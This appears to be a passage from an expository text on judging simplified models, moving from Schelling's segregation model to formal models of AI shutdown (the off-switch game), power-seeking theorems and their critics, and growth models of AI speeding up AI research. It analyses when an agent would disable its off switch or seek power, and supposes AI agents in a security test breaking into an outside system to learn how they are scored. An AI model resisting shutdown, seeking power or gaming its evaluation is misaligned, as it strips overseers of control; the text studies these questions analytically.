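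He applies the same standard to the claim that a model explains part of what happens even when its prediction fails. A physicist has two reasons to say that a masked force is still acting. Its law has succeeded in the laboratory, and she has reason to think the same force acts outside it. Economists usually lack the second reason. In 1994 David Card and Alan Krueger studied a rise in the minimum wage that was followed by higher employment. Northcott observes that when economists consider a much larger rise, they assume that the tendency to raise employment has gone, rather than that something else is masking it.

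Northcott's demand is reasonable for claims that a mechanism operates in a particular place. It is too strict for a how-possibly explanation, which can refute a claim of impossibility without predicting anything. The demand also leaves open how much success is enough. In a passage about Schelling's work on strategic commitment, Alexandrova and Northcott remark that his models have had no major predictive or experimental successes. The tipping model now has at least a partial success. Card and colleagues found, as the model implied, that there was a jump, that it came later in more tolerant cities, and that rents did not fall sharply with it. But they had to estimate each city's tipping point from the data, because the model does not determine where it is.

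### Assessing a simplified model

We can combine these cases with those in earlier sections into a procedure. We will illustrate it with the claim that white families' choices helped to keep American cities segregated.

1. State the causal claim in a sentence that could be false, and name the target. "Preferences cause segregation" is too vague. "After 1970, white families in American cities left or avoided neighbourhoods because the minority share was rising, and this made it rise further" is specific enough to test. The sentence should also make clear whether the cause merely tends to produce the effect, was operating in this case, or settled the outcome.

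2. Sort the assumptions by what they do. Some shut out other causes, as when Schelling left out landlords and lenders. Some only make the problem manageable, such as the square grid. Others describe the cause itself, such as the demand that half of one's neighbours be alike. If an assumption of this last kind is false, it is no defence to say that its effect is negligible.

3. Vary the assumptions that may be driving the result, beginning with any that affect the balance between opposing influences. In the town with two districts, these influences are the pull of one's own kind and all the other reasons for choosing a home, and a modest change in their relative strength reverses the outcome. The order in which Schelling's counters moved made much less difference.

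4. Check that the parts of the mechanism exist in the target, using evidence other than the outcome that the model is supposed to explain. The comparison of next-door neighbours does this for the claim that people move because of who lives nearby. If nobody has looked for the parts, the model remains a how-possibly explanation, however well its results match the facts.

5. Look for traces that rival mechanisms would not leave. A segregated map is not such a trace, because discrimination by landlords would produce one too. A sudden drop in white population growth, far from any existing minority district, is much better. The researcher should work out what each rival predicts before looking, and should not use the same data to adjust the model and to test it.

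6. Estimate the size of the effect. In a tract of 4,000 people, the drop of 12.1 percentage points in the 1970s amounts to about 480 fewer white residents after ten years, compared with a similar tract just below the tipping point. That is a large effect on one neighbourhood. It does not tell us how much of a whole city's segregation is due to tipping, because that also depends on how many tracts tipped and on what landlords, lenders and differences in income would have done anyway.

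The steps assume that we can study the parts of a mechanism separately and then draw conclusions about the whole. When the parts change one another's effects, as the auction rules did, a modeller has to go beyond step 4 and test the whole arrangement under conditions close to those where people will use it, then test it again when those conditions change.

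## What can models of ideal agents tell us about advanced AI?

Researchers who worry about advanced AI often reason about **ideal agents**, which always take the action with the highest expected utility. An action's expected utility is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. No person or program chooses this well outside very simple settings. But the idealisation lets us use an agent's goals and options to work out what it would do, without knowing how its software works.

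In 2008 the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that most goals give a machine a reason to avoid being switched off. In Stuart Russell's version, you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. Others replied that a machine won't resist being switched off unless someone programs it to value its own survival. Two mathematical models bear on this dispute. One describes an agent with a reason to leave its off switch alone, and the other implies that such agents are exceptions. In both, saying that a machine "prefers" an option means only that the option has the higher expected utility.

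### A robot with an off switch

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that is considering an action, such as cancelling all of its owner's meetings for tomorrow. The robot wants whatever is best for her, but it doesn't know whether she would want it to take this action. It can act at once without consulting her, switch itself off, or defer to her by telling her the plan and waiting for her to either allow it or press the off switch.

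Suppose the action is worth +10 to her with probability *p* and −10 otherwise, and switching the robot off is worth 0. If *p* is 0.6, acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If the robot defers and she never makes a mistake, she allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad, so deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

If the human is faultless, deferring to her is never worse than the other two options, and it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to the theorem in decision theory that free information never makes a rational agent worse off, with the human's decision as the information.

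The result depends on her pressing the switch *because* the action is bad. If lightning triggered the switch half the time, whether or not the action was bad, deferring would be worth only half as much as acting, and the robot would do better to disconnect the switch.

The best argument for this model is that it refutes a claim of impossibility, as Schelling's chequerboard did. The robot in the game maximises expected utility and positively prefers to keep its off switch working. One might have concluded from earlier work by Nate Soares and colleagues that no such agent was possible. They had tried to adjust a machine's goals so that it would accept being switched off, and had at best made it indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off.

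### When the human makes mistakes

To say more than this, we need to know what happens when the human isn't faultless. Suppose she makes the wrong decision with probability *e*, whether the action is good or bad. Deferring is then worth

10*p*(1 − *e*) − 10(1 − *p*)*e* = 10(*p* − *e*)

while acting at once is worth 20*p* − 10. When *p* is above one half, deferring is better only if *e* is less than 1 − *p*.

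| | *p* = 0.6 | *p* = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 2 | 9 |
| Defer to a human who never errs | 6 | 9.5 |
| Defer to a human who errs one time in ten | 5 | 8.5 |
| Defer to a human who errs four times in ten | 2 | 5.5 |

The condition means that the robot, which is wrong with probability 1 − *p* if it acts, defers only to someone who is wrong less often. At *p* = 0.6 it should defer to anyone who errs less than 40 per cent of the time. At *p* = 0.95 the limit is 5 per cent, and few people are that reliable about anything complicated. The assumption of a faultless human is therefore negligible when the robot is unsure, but not when it is confident. It also becomes less safe as machines get better at predicting what people want, unless people's own decisions improve too.

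Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that a robot should not always defer. In their example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not give the toddler an off switch.

The 5 per cent limit assumes equal stakes, which gives defenders of the model a good reply. Suppose the action is still good with probability 0.95, but a bad outcome is worth −100 instead of −10. Acting is now worth 9.5 − 5 = 4.5. Deferring to someone who errs one time in ten is worth 8.55 − 0.5 = 8.05, and it remains better if she errs less than about 34 per cent of the time. People probably also make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues include this in their version, in which the human mostly errs over decisions that hardly matter. An off switch is mainly for preventing disasters, and the reason to defer is strongest in those cases.

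They also derive a general formula for a robot whose beliefs about the action's value follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ²:

advantage of deferring = σ² × *r* − |μ| × *c*

Here *r* is how much the human's chance of allowing the action rises, on average, with each extra unit of value, and *c* is the chance that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is the benefit of her judgement, which is zero if the robot is certain or if her decisions are unrelated to the action's value. The second is the loss from being overruled at random. The formula shows that uncertainty and a responsive human are both necessary.

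*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a compatible result in a version where the human first sends the robot a signal about her preferences. If she is boundedly rational, the robot leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain. But uncertainty isn't sufficient. In the table, a robot with *p* = 0.95 is uncertain but still bypasses a human who errs one time in ten.

A designer might respond by making the robot as unsure as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated this and found that a robot with more uncertainty than its evidence warrants defers more readily but is less useful to its owner, especially when it has many actions to choose from. Too little uncertainty is more dangerous, because an overconfident robot avoids the correction it needs. Suppose that an action gains 10 if it is good and loses 10 if it is bad. The robot is 95 per cent sure the action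 is good when the evidence supports only 60, and its owner errs one time in ten. The robot acts at once, expecting to gain 9, but gains only 2 on average, when deferring would have gained 5.

The model leaves out other ways of learning what people want. If the robot could find out from old emails whether its owner would mind the cancellations, it might do best to disable the switch, read the emails and then decide. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this omission an important limitation.

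The remaining claim is about a tendency. Uncertainty about what someone wants gives an agent that is trying to satisfy them a reason to accept correction, provided the corrections reflect what they want. The words "trying to satisfy them" describe part of the cause, so they need to be roughly true of a real machine, just as firms must roughly pursue profit for that pursuit to explain prices. If the robot cared only about making coffee, it would learn nothing about how to make more from its owner's decision, just as it would learn nothing from the lightning.

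### Why most goals favour keeping options open

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) ask what ideal agents do when we don't know their goals. They use a **Markov decision process**, which consists of a set of states, the actions that lead from one state to another, and a reward for each state. A policy specifies an action for every state, and an optimal policy is one that earns the most reward.

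Suppose an agent stands at a fork. The left branch leads to a single end state, A. The right branch leads to a junction from which the agent can go on to B, C or D. Once the agent reaches an end state, it stays there forever, so only that state's reward matters. There are 24 ways to assign four different rewards to the four end states. The highest reward is at A in 6 of these and at B, C or D in the other 18, so going right is optimal for three-quarters of the assignments.

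The proof matches every goal that favours the left with three variants that favour the right. If A has the highest reward, as when the rewards are 4 for A, 3 for B, 2 for C and 1 for D, then swapping A's reward with that of B, C or D makes going right optimal. This holds whatever the four numbers are. Turner and colleagues prove similar results for much larger environments, as long as the options on one side include a copy of those on the other.

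They define the **power** of a state as, roughly, how well an ideal agent starting there could do on average across many possible goals. If each reward is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, the reward at A averages 0.5, while the highest of the rewards at B, C and D averages 0.75. The junction therefore has more power than A, and going right counts as seeking power.

Now let A stand for being switched off. An agent that has been switched off cannot reach any other state, while one that is still running usually can. So for most goals, the optimal policy avoids being switched off. Similarly, in the video game Pac-Man, a player who runs into a ghost is stuck on one final screen, while a player who escapes can still reach thousands of other screens.

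This is the best defence of Omohundro's argument. Sceptics had suggested that people who fear power-seeking machines are projecting human instincts onto them. The agent at the fork has no instincts and places no value on survival, but it still avoids the off switch because the other branch leads to more of the things it might want.

Optimal policies do not always seek power, so the result is also less trivial than it may look. Turner and colleagues describe an environment in which one path can lead to three end states and another to only two of them. The first path gives the agent more power (0.75 against 0.67), but it is a detour, and the second path is optimal for two-thirds of goals.

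### What optimality and symmetry contribute

At the fork, the optimality assumption means that the agent always finds the best end state and goes there, however small the advantage. If the agent has never discovered C and D, it compares only A and B and goes right for 12 of the 24 assignments, so the tendency disappears even though the environment is the same. Turner and colleagues make a similar point with a state that offers an astronomical number of actions, only two of which lead anywhere unusual. An ideal agent has more power in that state, but a real learner would never find those two actions.

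A penalty for going right also affects how often the agent does so. Suppose the four rewards are 1, 2, 3 and 4, and going right carries a penalty of 1.5. The agent now goes right only when A's reward is 1 or 2, which is again the case in 12 of the 24 assignments. If the penalty is 2.5, it goes right in only 6. The theorem still holds, but it no longer applies to this fork, because the penalty makes the two branches unlike each other.

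The other important assumption is that every way of assigning the rewards counts equally, so "most goals" means "18 out of 24". This count can be used to predict what real machines will do only if their goals are spread in a similar way. Engineers do not choose goals by assigning rewards at random. If A means "finish the job and switch off", and the engineers manage to give A the highest reward nine times out of ten, their machines will go left nine times out of ten, even though the count of 18 in 24 is still correct.

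Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some assignments may be more likely than others, and that designers usually try to specify a good goal. They add that it may be hard to find goals that don't reward harmful power-seeking. That may well be true, but it is a claim about engineering that the theorem cannot support.

The count also depends on what the rewards are assigned to. If the reward depended only on whether the machine was running, B, C and D would have the same reward, leaving only two orderings, one favoring each branch. The outcome on Hotelling's street similarly depended on the form of the travel costs. Anyone applying the theorem to a real machine has to say which outcomes the machine's goals distinguish, because the mathematics doesn't determine this.

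### Agents that are not optimal

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, drop the assumption that agents act optimally. They call a way of making decisions **retargetable** if changing some setting, such as the goal, can redirect it from one set of outcomes to a larger one. They prove that a retargetable decision-maker reaches an outcome in the larger set for most settings, in the same sense of "most" as before.

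They illustrate this with a simplified Pac-Man that has three outcomes. The player dies at once, eats a cherry or eats an apple.

| How the player chooses | What changes | How often the player survives |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the outcome with the highest utility | The order of three utilities | 4 of 6 orders |
| Takes an outcome at random | Nothing | 2 times in 3 |
| Dies if a setting is 1, survives if it is 2 to 6 | The setting | 5 of 6 settings |
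| Always dies | Nothing | Never |

The first three are retargetable and the last is not. Like the general proof of the Volterra principle, this result replaces an exact assumption with a broader one that real systems might meet. This addresses the objection that only a perfect agent would behave this way.

The new theorem is general enough to cover the third player in the table, a die with "survive" on five of its faces, which has no goals and compares nothing. In the original model, the agent avoided death because dying would deprive it of something it wanted. That mechanism produces the pattern the new theorem identifies, but a loaded die produces it too. So if we saw the pattern in a real system, we could not conclude from it that the system was pursuing survival as a means to anything.

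The theorem can also predict opposite behaviour, depending on whether the agent cares about its moves or their results. Turner and Tadepalli discuss *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player starts on a platform and can climb down, climb up, go left, go right or jump. Suppose that every move except climbing down is fatal. If rewards depend on the moves themselves, each goal that favours climbing down has four variants that favour something else, so most goals lead to death. If rewards depend on where the player ends up, most goals lead to survival, because there is much more to see outside the first room. Turner and Tadepalli say that retargetability over moves seems less worrying and less useful in practice.

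### From options to power over people

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow argues in *Instrumental Divergence* that even if the theorem does apply to some future machine, much less follows than people have assumed. He distinguishes the claim that resources or power would be useful to the machine from the claim that it would be rational for the machine to pursue them. People conflate the two when they say "the machine has an incentive." Gallow would find it useful to be a billionaire, but he isn't trying to become one, because trying would take time he would rather spend on other things and would probably fail.

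Some people reply that a superintelligent machine could acquire resources at very little cost. Gallow answers that a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so this reply already assumes something about the machine's desires. His answer succeeds against claims made in complete ignorance of what the machine wants, but it is weaker against someone who has evidence about the machine and can estimate the time and risk of a particular plan.

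Gallow then supposes, for the sake of argument, that a machine's desires are chosen at random from all possible desires, and asks which choices become more likely. He finds three biases: towards choices that leave less to chance, towards keeping its present desires, and towards choices that allow it more choices later. He finds no general bias towards survival, self-improvement or acquiring resources. Even the three biases he finds may be slight, because he counts a choice as favoured if it is at all more likely than it would be if every choice were equally likely.

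The fork example illustrates his third bias and shows why he doesn't equate it with a desire for power. Each of the four end states is best in 6 of the 24 assignments, so B is no more likely to be best than A. The machine usually goes right only because three of the four end states are there. The result would be the same whether those three were control of a power station, a bank and an army or three colours of paint, because the theorem depends only on the number of options.

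Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is more favourable but still cautious. He finds at least an element of truth in the claim that power is useful for a wide range of goals. However, the claim may not help us much with prediction, because we cannot always rank an agent's options by how much power they give. We could rank them at the fork, since one side had everything the other had and more, but it would be harder to rank money against secrecy.

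*What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad 2024) disputes the argument that machines will permanently disempower humanity. That argument works only if machines would pursue power to a catastrophic degree. Money and power would help nearly all of us get what we want, and most of us pursue some money. But few of us would rob a bank, and hardly anyone tries to rule the world, because we have other goals that hold us back. A theorem about keeping options open does not show that a machine would lack such goals.

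Thorstad also objects that the theorems assume almost nothing about the people who design the machines. We want to know what will happen given the choices designers actually make, but the theorems show at most that designers need to make some choice. He adds that the argument treats machines as clever enough to defeat humanity, yet the models describe them with simple forms of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. Psychologists consider such models inadequate even for describing human thought.

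The objection about designers is more damaging than the one about simplicity, because it concerns the step from counting goals to predicting behaviour. The objection about simplicity needs more support, because a model may leave out most of how an agent thinks and still be right about one influence on its choices, as von Thünen's model was about distance. Thorstad would have to show that richer reasoning changes that influence. He suggests that it might, because a machine able to reason about morality could see why it should not disempower people. He cites evidence that existing systems can reproduce many human moral judgements, but he accepts that understanding a reason is different from acting on it.

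In a later paper, *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) extends the criticism from the theorems to the other leading defences of the idea, and argues that none of them establishes a version strong enough to support the catastrophic conclusion. Even if these arguments fail, other evidence could still show that such a catastrophe is likely.

### Do trained systems contain these mechanisms?

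Developers train modern AI systems rather than writing goals into them directly. During training, an algorithm adjusts the system so that behaviour that earned reward becomes more common. The resulting system may or may not have the reward as its goal. Similarly, a dog that has learned to sit for biscuits may keep sitting when there are none.

This difference explains Turner's later doubts. Turner and Tadepalli already warn that a capable trained system is not necessarily best understood as pursuing its reward. Turner has since said that his first paper strongly makes this mistake, and he now considers optimal policies a misleading way to think about AI safety. A critic had objected that the optimal policy for a human would probably include being born with unlimited knowledge, which tells us nothing about how people behave. Turner defended optimal policies at the time but later wrote that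 the critic had been right. He still thinks the theorems are informative about systems that choose between plans by comparing their outcomes.

So the theorems, like Schelling's model, describe possible mechanisms, and further evidence is needed to show that these mechanisms operate in real systems. For AI, that means evidence about what training produces. For the power-seeking mechanism to operate, a trained system would have to compare outcomes, be able to find the routes to them, and have goals that make the extra options worth what it takes to get them. For the off-switch mechanism to operate, the system would have to aim at what people want, be unsure what that is, and treat their interventions as evidence about it.

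*Montezuma's Revenge* provides some evidence about finding the routes. Turner and Tadepalli report that DQN, a learning algorithm from 2015, explores too poorly to leave the first room. No choice of reward for keys or swords can redirect it to the other rooms, so the theorem does not apply to it. Go-Explore, a 2021 algorithm that remembers places it has found and returns to them, probably can be redirected. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better algorithms will generally be more retargetable, since an algorithm is useful partly because we can give it different tasks. This is plausible, but two algorithms playing one game provide little evidence for it.

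They used the same reasoning to explain why training an agent to complete a task was not yet dangerous in 2022. Agents at the time did have something to gain, in the theorem's sense, from staying switched on, but they could not learn the complicated series of actions needed to resist their designers. If this inability was the main safeguard, it weakens as agents become more capable.

Behaviour alone is poor evidence for either mechanism. A system that lets people switch it off may be unsure what they want, as in the off-switch game, but it may also have learned to obey instructions or never have discovered that it could do anything else. A system that interferes with its own shutdown may be protecting its ability to reach a goal, or it may have learned in training to remove whatever interrupts a task.

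We can separate these explanations by changing a factor that matters to only one of them. In the off-switch game, a robot that is 95 per cent sure of its plan should defer to a supervisor who errs 2 per cent of the time, because deferring is then worth 9.3 and acting only 9. It should bypass a supervisor who errs 10 per cent of the time. A system that merely obeys would treat the two supervisors alike. To test why a system resists shutdown, an experimenter could tell it that another copy will finish the task. If it resists to get the task done, it should now resist less. If it has a habit of removing interruptions, the news should make little difference. Experimenters would also have to check that the system had understood what they told it and was not just reacting to a test.

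Without such comparisons, even a dramatic case could remain unclear. Suppose a large group of AI agents taking a security test work together to break into a computer system outside it. Investigators read their messages and conclude that most of the agents were trying to find out how the test was scored. We could then no longer rely on agents being unable to carry out a long series of unauthorised actions, but we still wouldn't know why these agents had done so.

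The break-in would fit the power-seeking model fairly well, since access to more systems is useful for many goals and knowing how a test is scored helps agents pass it. But we would also expect it if training had often rewarded agents for working out how they were being scored, so that they did so by habit, whether or not it served any further goal. Some agents might also have joined in what others had started. To tell these explanations apart, investigators would need to know what the same agents do when learning about the scoring cannot improve their results, and when no other agent has gone first.

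## What can growth models tell us about AI speeding up AI research?

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good predicted that an ultraintelligent machine would design even better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. Researchers now study this idea, often called recursive self-improvement, with growth models that economists first built to explain innovation. These models track only how fast software improves and how the improvement affects the next round of research. Unlike models of ideal agents, they don't include what a machine wants.

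People who say that AI will improve itself may be making any of three claims, each of which needs evidence beyond what the previous one needs. The weakest is that feedback exists, so that better AI helps researchers improve AI further. This is true of many technologies; a blacksmith, for example, can use a good hammer to make a better one. A stronger claim is that the feedback is strong enough for progress to keep getting faster even if nobody adds more researchers or chips, which *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) calls **self-sustaining acceleration**. The third claim is that this will happen by a particular date.

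### The basic model

Let *S* stand for the capability of AI software and *R* for the research effort that goes into improving it. In the basic model,

growth rate of *S* = *a* × *R*^λ × *S*^(−β)

where *a* is a constant. The exponent λ describes what extra research effort achieves. It is usually below 1, because researchers who work at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. If λ is 0.6, doubling the effort makes progress only 52 per cent faster. The exponent β describes how much harder it becomes to find new ideas once researchers have used the easy ones. If β is 0.5, each doubling of *S* cuts the growth rate by 29 per cent.

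With a fixed number of human researchers, each doubling of *S* therefore takes 41 per cent longer than the last. Economists have found something similar in industries from farming to semiconductors, where steady progress has required more and more researchers.

Now suppose that AI does all the research. If better software lets the same chips run twice as many automated researchers, then *R* doubles whenever *S* does. The growth rate becomes *a* × *S*^(λ − β), so growth accelerates if λ is greater than β. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, each doubling takes 7 per cent less time than the one before. If the first takes six months, the rest follow like this:

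| Time since the start | Software has improved | The next doubling takes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1-fold | 6 months |
| 3.7 years | 1,000-fold | 3 months |
| 5.6 years | 1 million-fold | 6 weeks |
| 6.5 years | 1 billion-fold | 3 weeks |
| 7.5 years | Infinitely | – |

Each doubling time is shorter than the last by the same proportion, so infinitely many of them fit into seven and a half years. If the values of λ and β were swapped, each doubling would take 7 per cent longer than the last, and *S* would never become infinite. So even with full automation, Good's conclusion depends on whether extra research effort outweighs the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

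### Is the infinity harmless?

No software can become infinitely capable, so the last row of the table is false of any real system. We can correct this by adding a limit, as we did for the prey in Volterra's equations. If we assume that software can improve at most 1,000-fold, we multiply the growth rate by (1 − *S*/1,000), with *S* starting at 1. Growth then accelerates until software has improved about 91-fold, and slows down after that.

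With this correction, each improvement still speeds up the next as long as software is far from its limit, but the acceleration is smaller. At its fastest, progress is only 43 per cent faster than at the start. If the limit is a million-fold improvement instead, progress peaks at about 2.8 times its starting rate. Researchers can therefore ignore the limit at first when asking whether feedback can speed up research, but they have to estimate it to find out by how much.

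Forethought, a research group that studies the arrival of advanced AI, has tried to estimate the limit. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) based their estimate partly on asking people how software might become more efficient than the human brain and how large they guessed the gains would be. In an online discussion of the paper, one author called these estimates especially speculative and conceded that the true uncertainty was much wider than the range in their simulations. He said a wider range would make very dramatic explosions more likely. It would presumably also make modest explosions more likely.

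Cunningham and colleagues define an intelligence explosion as capabilities reaching infinity in a finite time. That will never happen, which is a good reason to ask about acceleration instead. Progress that sped up for three years and then levelled off could still matter a great deal.

### When research also needs computing power

AI researchers test ideas by training trial models, which uses a lot of computing power. The basic model omits these experiments, and unlike the missing limit, this omission can change the sign of the result.

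Let *K* be a fixed stock of computing power for experiments. One common formula for combining two inputs is *R* = *S*^0.5 × *K*^0.5. Doubling *S* now raises the research effort by only 41 per cent. The growth rate becomes proportional to *S*^(0.3 − 0.5), so each doubling takes 15 per cent longer than the last, even though λ and β haven't changed. Another formula is *R* = 2*SK*/(*S* + *K*). Here *R* stays below 2*K* however large *S* becomes, because automated researchers spend more and more of their time waiting for experiments to finish.

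In the next table, *S* and *K* start out equal, λ is 0.6, β is 0.5 and the first doubling always takes six months.

| Research effort | Second doubling | Tenth doubling |
|---|---|---|
| *S* | 5.6 months | 3 months |
| *S*^0.5 × *K*^0.5 | 6.9 months | 21 months |
| 2*SK*/(*S* + *K*) | 7.4 months | 8 years |
| A fixed number of humans | 8.5 months | 11 years |

Changing one formula reverses the result, much as a change in travel costs did on Hotelling's street. Feedback still exists in each of the first three rows, because better software increases the research effort, but in the second and third rows it is too weak to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

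The third formula also allows progress to speed up for a while. Suppose computing power is plentiful at first, with *K* a hundred times *S*. Growth then accelerates until software has improved 20-fold, at which point growth is 22 per cent faster than at the start. By the time software has improved about 125-fold, growth has fallen back to its starting rate, and it keeps falling. Anyone who measured progress early on would see real acceleration but would be wrong to expect it to continue.

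Cunningham and colleagues describe other ways such a growth spurt could end. AI may be good at improving one part of the training process but not another, which then takes up a growing share of the cost. Some parts also have a natural limit. If a piece of code already uses half of a chip's capacity, nobody can make it more than twice as efficient.

Human researchers can be a bottleneck too. Suppose a team spends a fifth of its time on tasks that only people can do, and AI takes over the rest. Even if AI finishes its share instantly, the team can do at most five times as much research. Running more copies of the same AI can't raise that limit, but a more capable AI that cut the human share to a tenth would double it. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) builds this difference into a growth model by treating improvements that get more AI research out of the same chips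 separately from those that shrink the share of tasks left to humans. But the model leaves out the computing power needed for experiments, so we can't use it to judge whether limited computing power would stop the acceleration.

A fixed stock of computing power is an idealisation. Cunningham and colleagues use an estimate that the world's stock of AI chips more than triples every year. If *K* grew at a steady rate in the second row of the table, *S* would eventually grow steadily too, at one and a half times the rate of *K*. Progress could be very fast, but it would depend on the growing supply of chips. If *K* instead grew in proportion to *S*, perhaps because revenue from better AI paid for more chips, *S*^0.5 × *K*^0.5 would again be proportional to *S*, and growth would accelerate as in the basic model. *Three types of intelligence explosion*, by Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, therefore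 treats feedback through software as one of three loops. Loops that depend on new chips are slower because someone has to build the factories and data centres. Cunningham and colleagues note that at least twenty American data-centre projects were cancelled in the first three months of 2026 because of local opposition.

### Can researchers replace chips?

Much therefore depends on how easily thinking can replace experiments. A clever researcher might get the same information from a smaller or better designed trial, though a sceptic would answer that even the cleverest researcher eventually has to test whether an idea works at full size. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the **elasticity of substitution**, σ. When σ is above 1, plenty of one input can make up for a shortage of the other, but when it is below 1, the scarce input limits output however much there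 is of the other. σ is 1 for *S*^0.5 × *K*^0.5 and one half for 2*SK*/(*S* + *K*).

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, worked out what each case implies when computing power is fixed and AI can replace human researchers. If σ is above 1, software growth explodes when λ exceeds β, as in the basic model. If σ is below 1, it explodes only when β is negative, which means ideas get easier to find as researchers discover more of them. They consider that fairly implausible, because human researchers could then have produced an explosion without AI.

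They then tried to estimate σ from the past behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. If companies can easily replace staff with computing power, they should buy much more of it per employee when its price falls relative to wages. Whitfill and Wu estimated σ at 2.58 from 27 observations, each covering one company in one year between 2014 and 2024. At that value, a 10 per cent rise in wages relative to the price of computing leads a company to use about 28 per cent more computing power per employee. On this estimate, a shortage of chips would not prevent an explosion.

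But AI models were also growing. If a company has ten times as much computing power for research and its best models are ten times as large, it can run no more full-size experiments than before. Whitfill and Wu made a second estimate from the same 27 observations, using the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run instead of its raw computing power. This gave a σ of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the estimate was statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

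Neither estimate is very secure. Whitfill and Wu point out that if the first specification were right, allowing for the size of the models should not have changed the answer, but it changed the answer completely. The second estimate relies on worse data. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for most companies' research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of training computing, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of full-size experiments constant, although it is one of the two inputs whose effects they want to compare. Cunningham and colleagues cite another estimate, that 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went to experiments and only 10 per cent to final training runs. The two figures may define research differently, and a constant error would do no harm, but an error that changed from year to year could ruin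 the second estimate.

We therefore can't yet tell from the data which row of the table is closest to the truth. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies could give teams randomly chosen amounts of staff and computing power and see how much each team achieves. This would be expensive. It would be cheaper to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both.

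### Evidence that AI speeds up AI research

We know much more about whether feedback exists. Most of the evidence comes from AI companies, which have information that outsiders lack but also have an interest in their own image.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes the company's move from people writing code on laptops to agents that write and edit whole files. According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, Anthropic says that its model Claude writes 80 per cent of the company's code, up from less than 5 per cent before it previewed its coding agent, and that code output per person has risen eightfold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. Willison (2026) describes an OpenAI chart on which the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rises from almost nothing in February 2026 to about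 $600 in late August.

These figures show that AI researchers use AI heavily, but not how much faster research goes. If writing code takes up three-tenths of a project and becomes eight times faster, the whole project becomes only 1.36 times faster. The spending figures measure inputs to research, not its output. Willison guesses that the steep rise in late July came when staff got access to a new model, and people may spend more on a tool because it is useful, expensive or new.

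Surveys get closer to the question, though they rely on people's opinions of their own productivity. Anthropic's engineers estimated that the company's model Claude Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. In a survey by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, technical workers put their own gains at 1.4 to 2 times. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate, and cite a study which found that AI made experienced programmers less productive in early 2025.

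In a direct test of agents working on their own, Tom Cunningham and three other researchers set them to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found some improvements cheaply, but after a few thousand dollars of spending they had almost stopped finding more. People continued to make progress, at an estimated cost of about $2,500 for each 1 per cent gain in speed. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an agent to a robot that helps with an apple harvest but can only reach the low branches. The agents' results came from a single run on one task, so we shouldn't conclude much from them about what later agents will be able to do.

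Taken together, this is good evidence that feedback exists. Even the sceptical results are about agents that do find improvements, and then run out.

### Is the feedback strong enough?

Cunningham and colleagues trace a small improvement around the feedback loop to find out whether the speed-up could sustain itself. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests. Suppose algorithms become 1 per cent more efficient, so that training a model of a given quality takes 1 per cent less computing power. From past models, they estimate that this raises the next model's score by about 0.065 points. The better model then adds to the research effort, which makes algorithms more efficient. They assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, which suggests that 1 per cent more effort eventually gives 1 per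 cent more efficiency.

The loop sustains itself if the original 1 per cent leads to at least another 1 per cent. This requires 0.065 points to add at least 1 per cent to the research effort, or about 15 per cent per point.

Nobody has measured how much each point adds to productivity. As a rough check, Cunningham and colleagues compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. They assume that the earlier model gave engineers no clear benefit and that the later models made them four times as productive, as Anthropic's staff reported. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point. At 15 per cent per point, the gain would have been more than ninefold. They conclude that the feedback is probably not yet self-sustaining.

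The 9 per cent is an average, and they think the gain per point has been rising. If productivity doubled over the first 12 points and doubled again over the last four, the recent gain would be 19 per cent per point, which is above the threshold. But if productivity only doubled over all 16 points, the average falls to 4 per cent.

The threshold is just as uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues list several estimates of how fast algorithms improve. The threefold figure covers only pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a language model, while one estimate for the whole process is tenfold a year. Research effort may also be growing faster than they assumed, given how quickly OpenAI has increased its use of coding agents. The last row below uses an invented figure to show the effect of faster growth in research effort.

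| Efficiency grows each year | Research effort grows each year | Gain per point needed |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3-fold | 15% |
| 10-fold | 3-fold | 7% |
| 3-fold | 10-fold | 32% |

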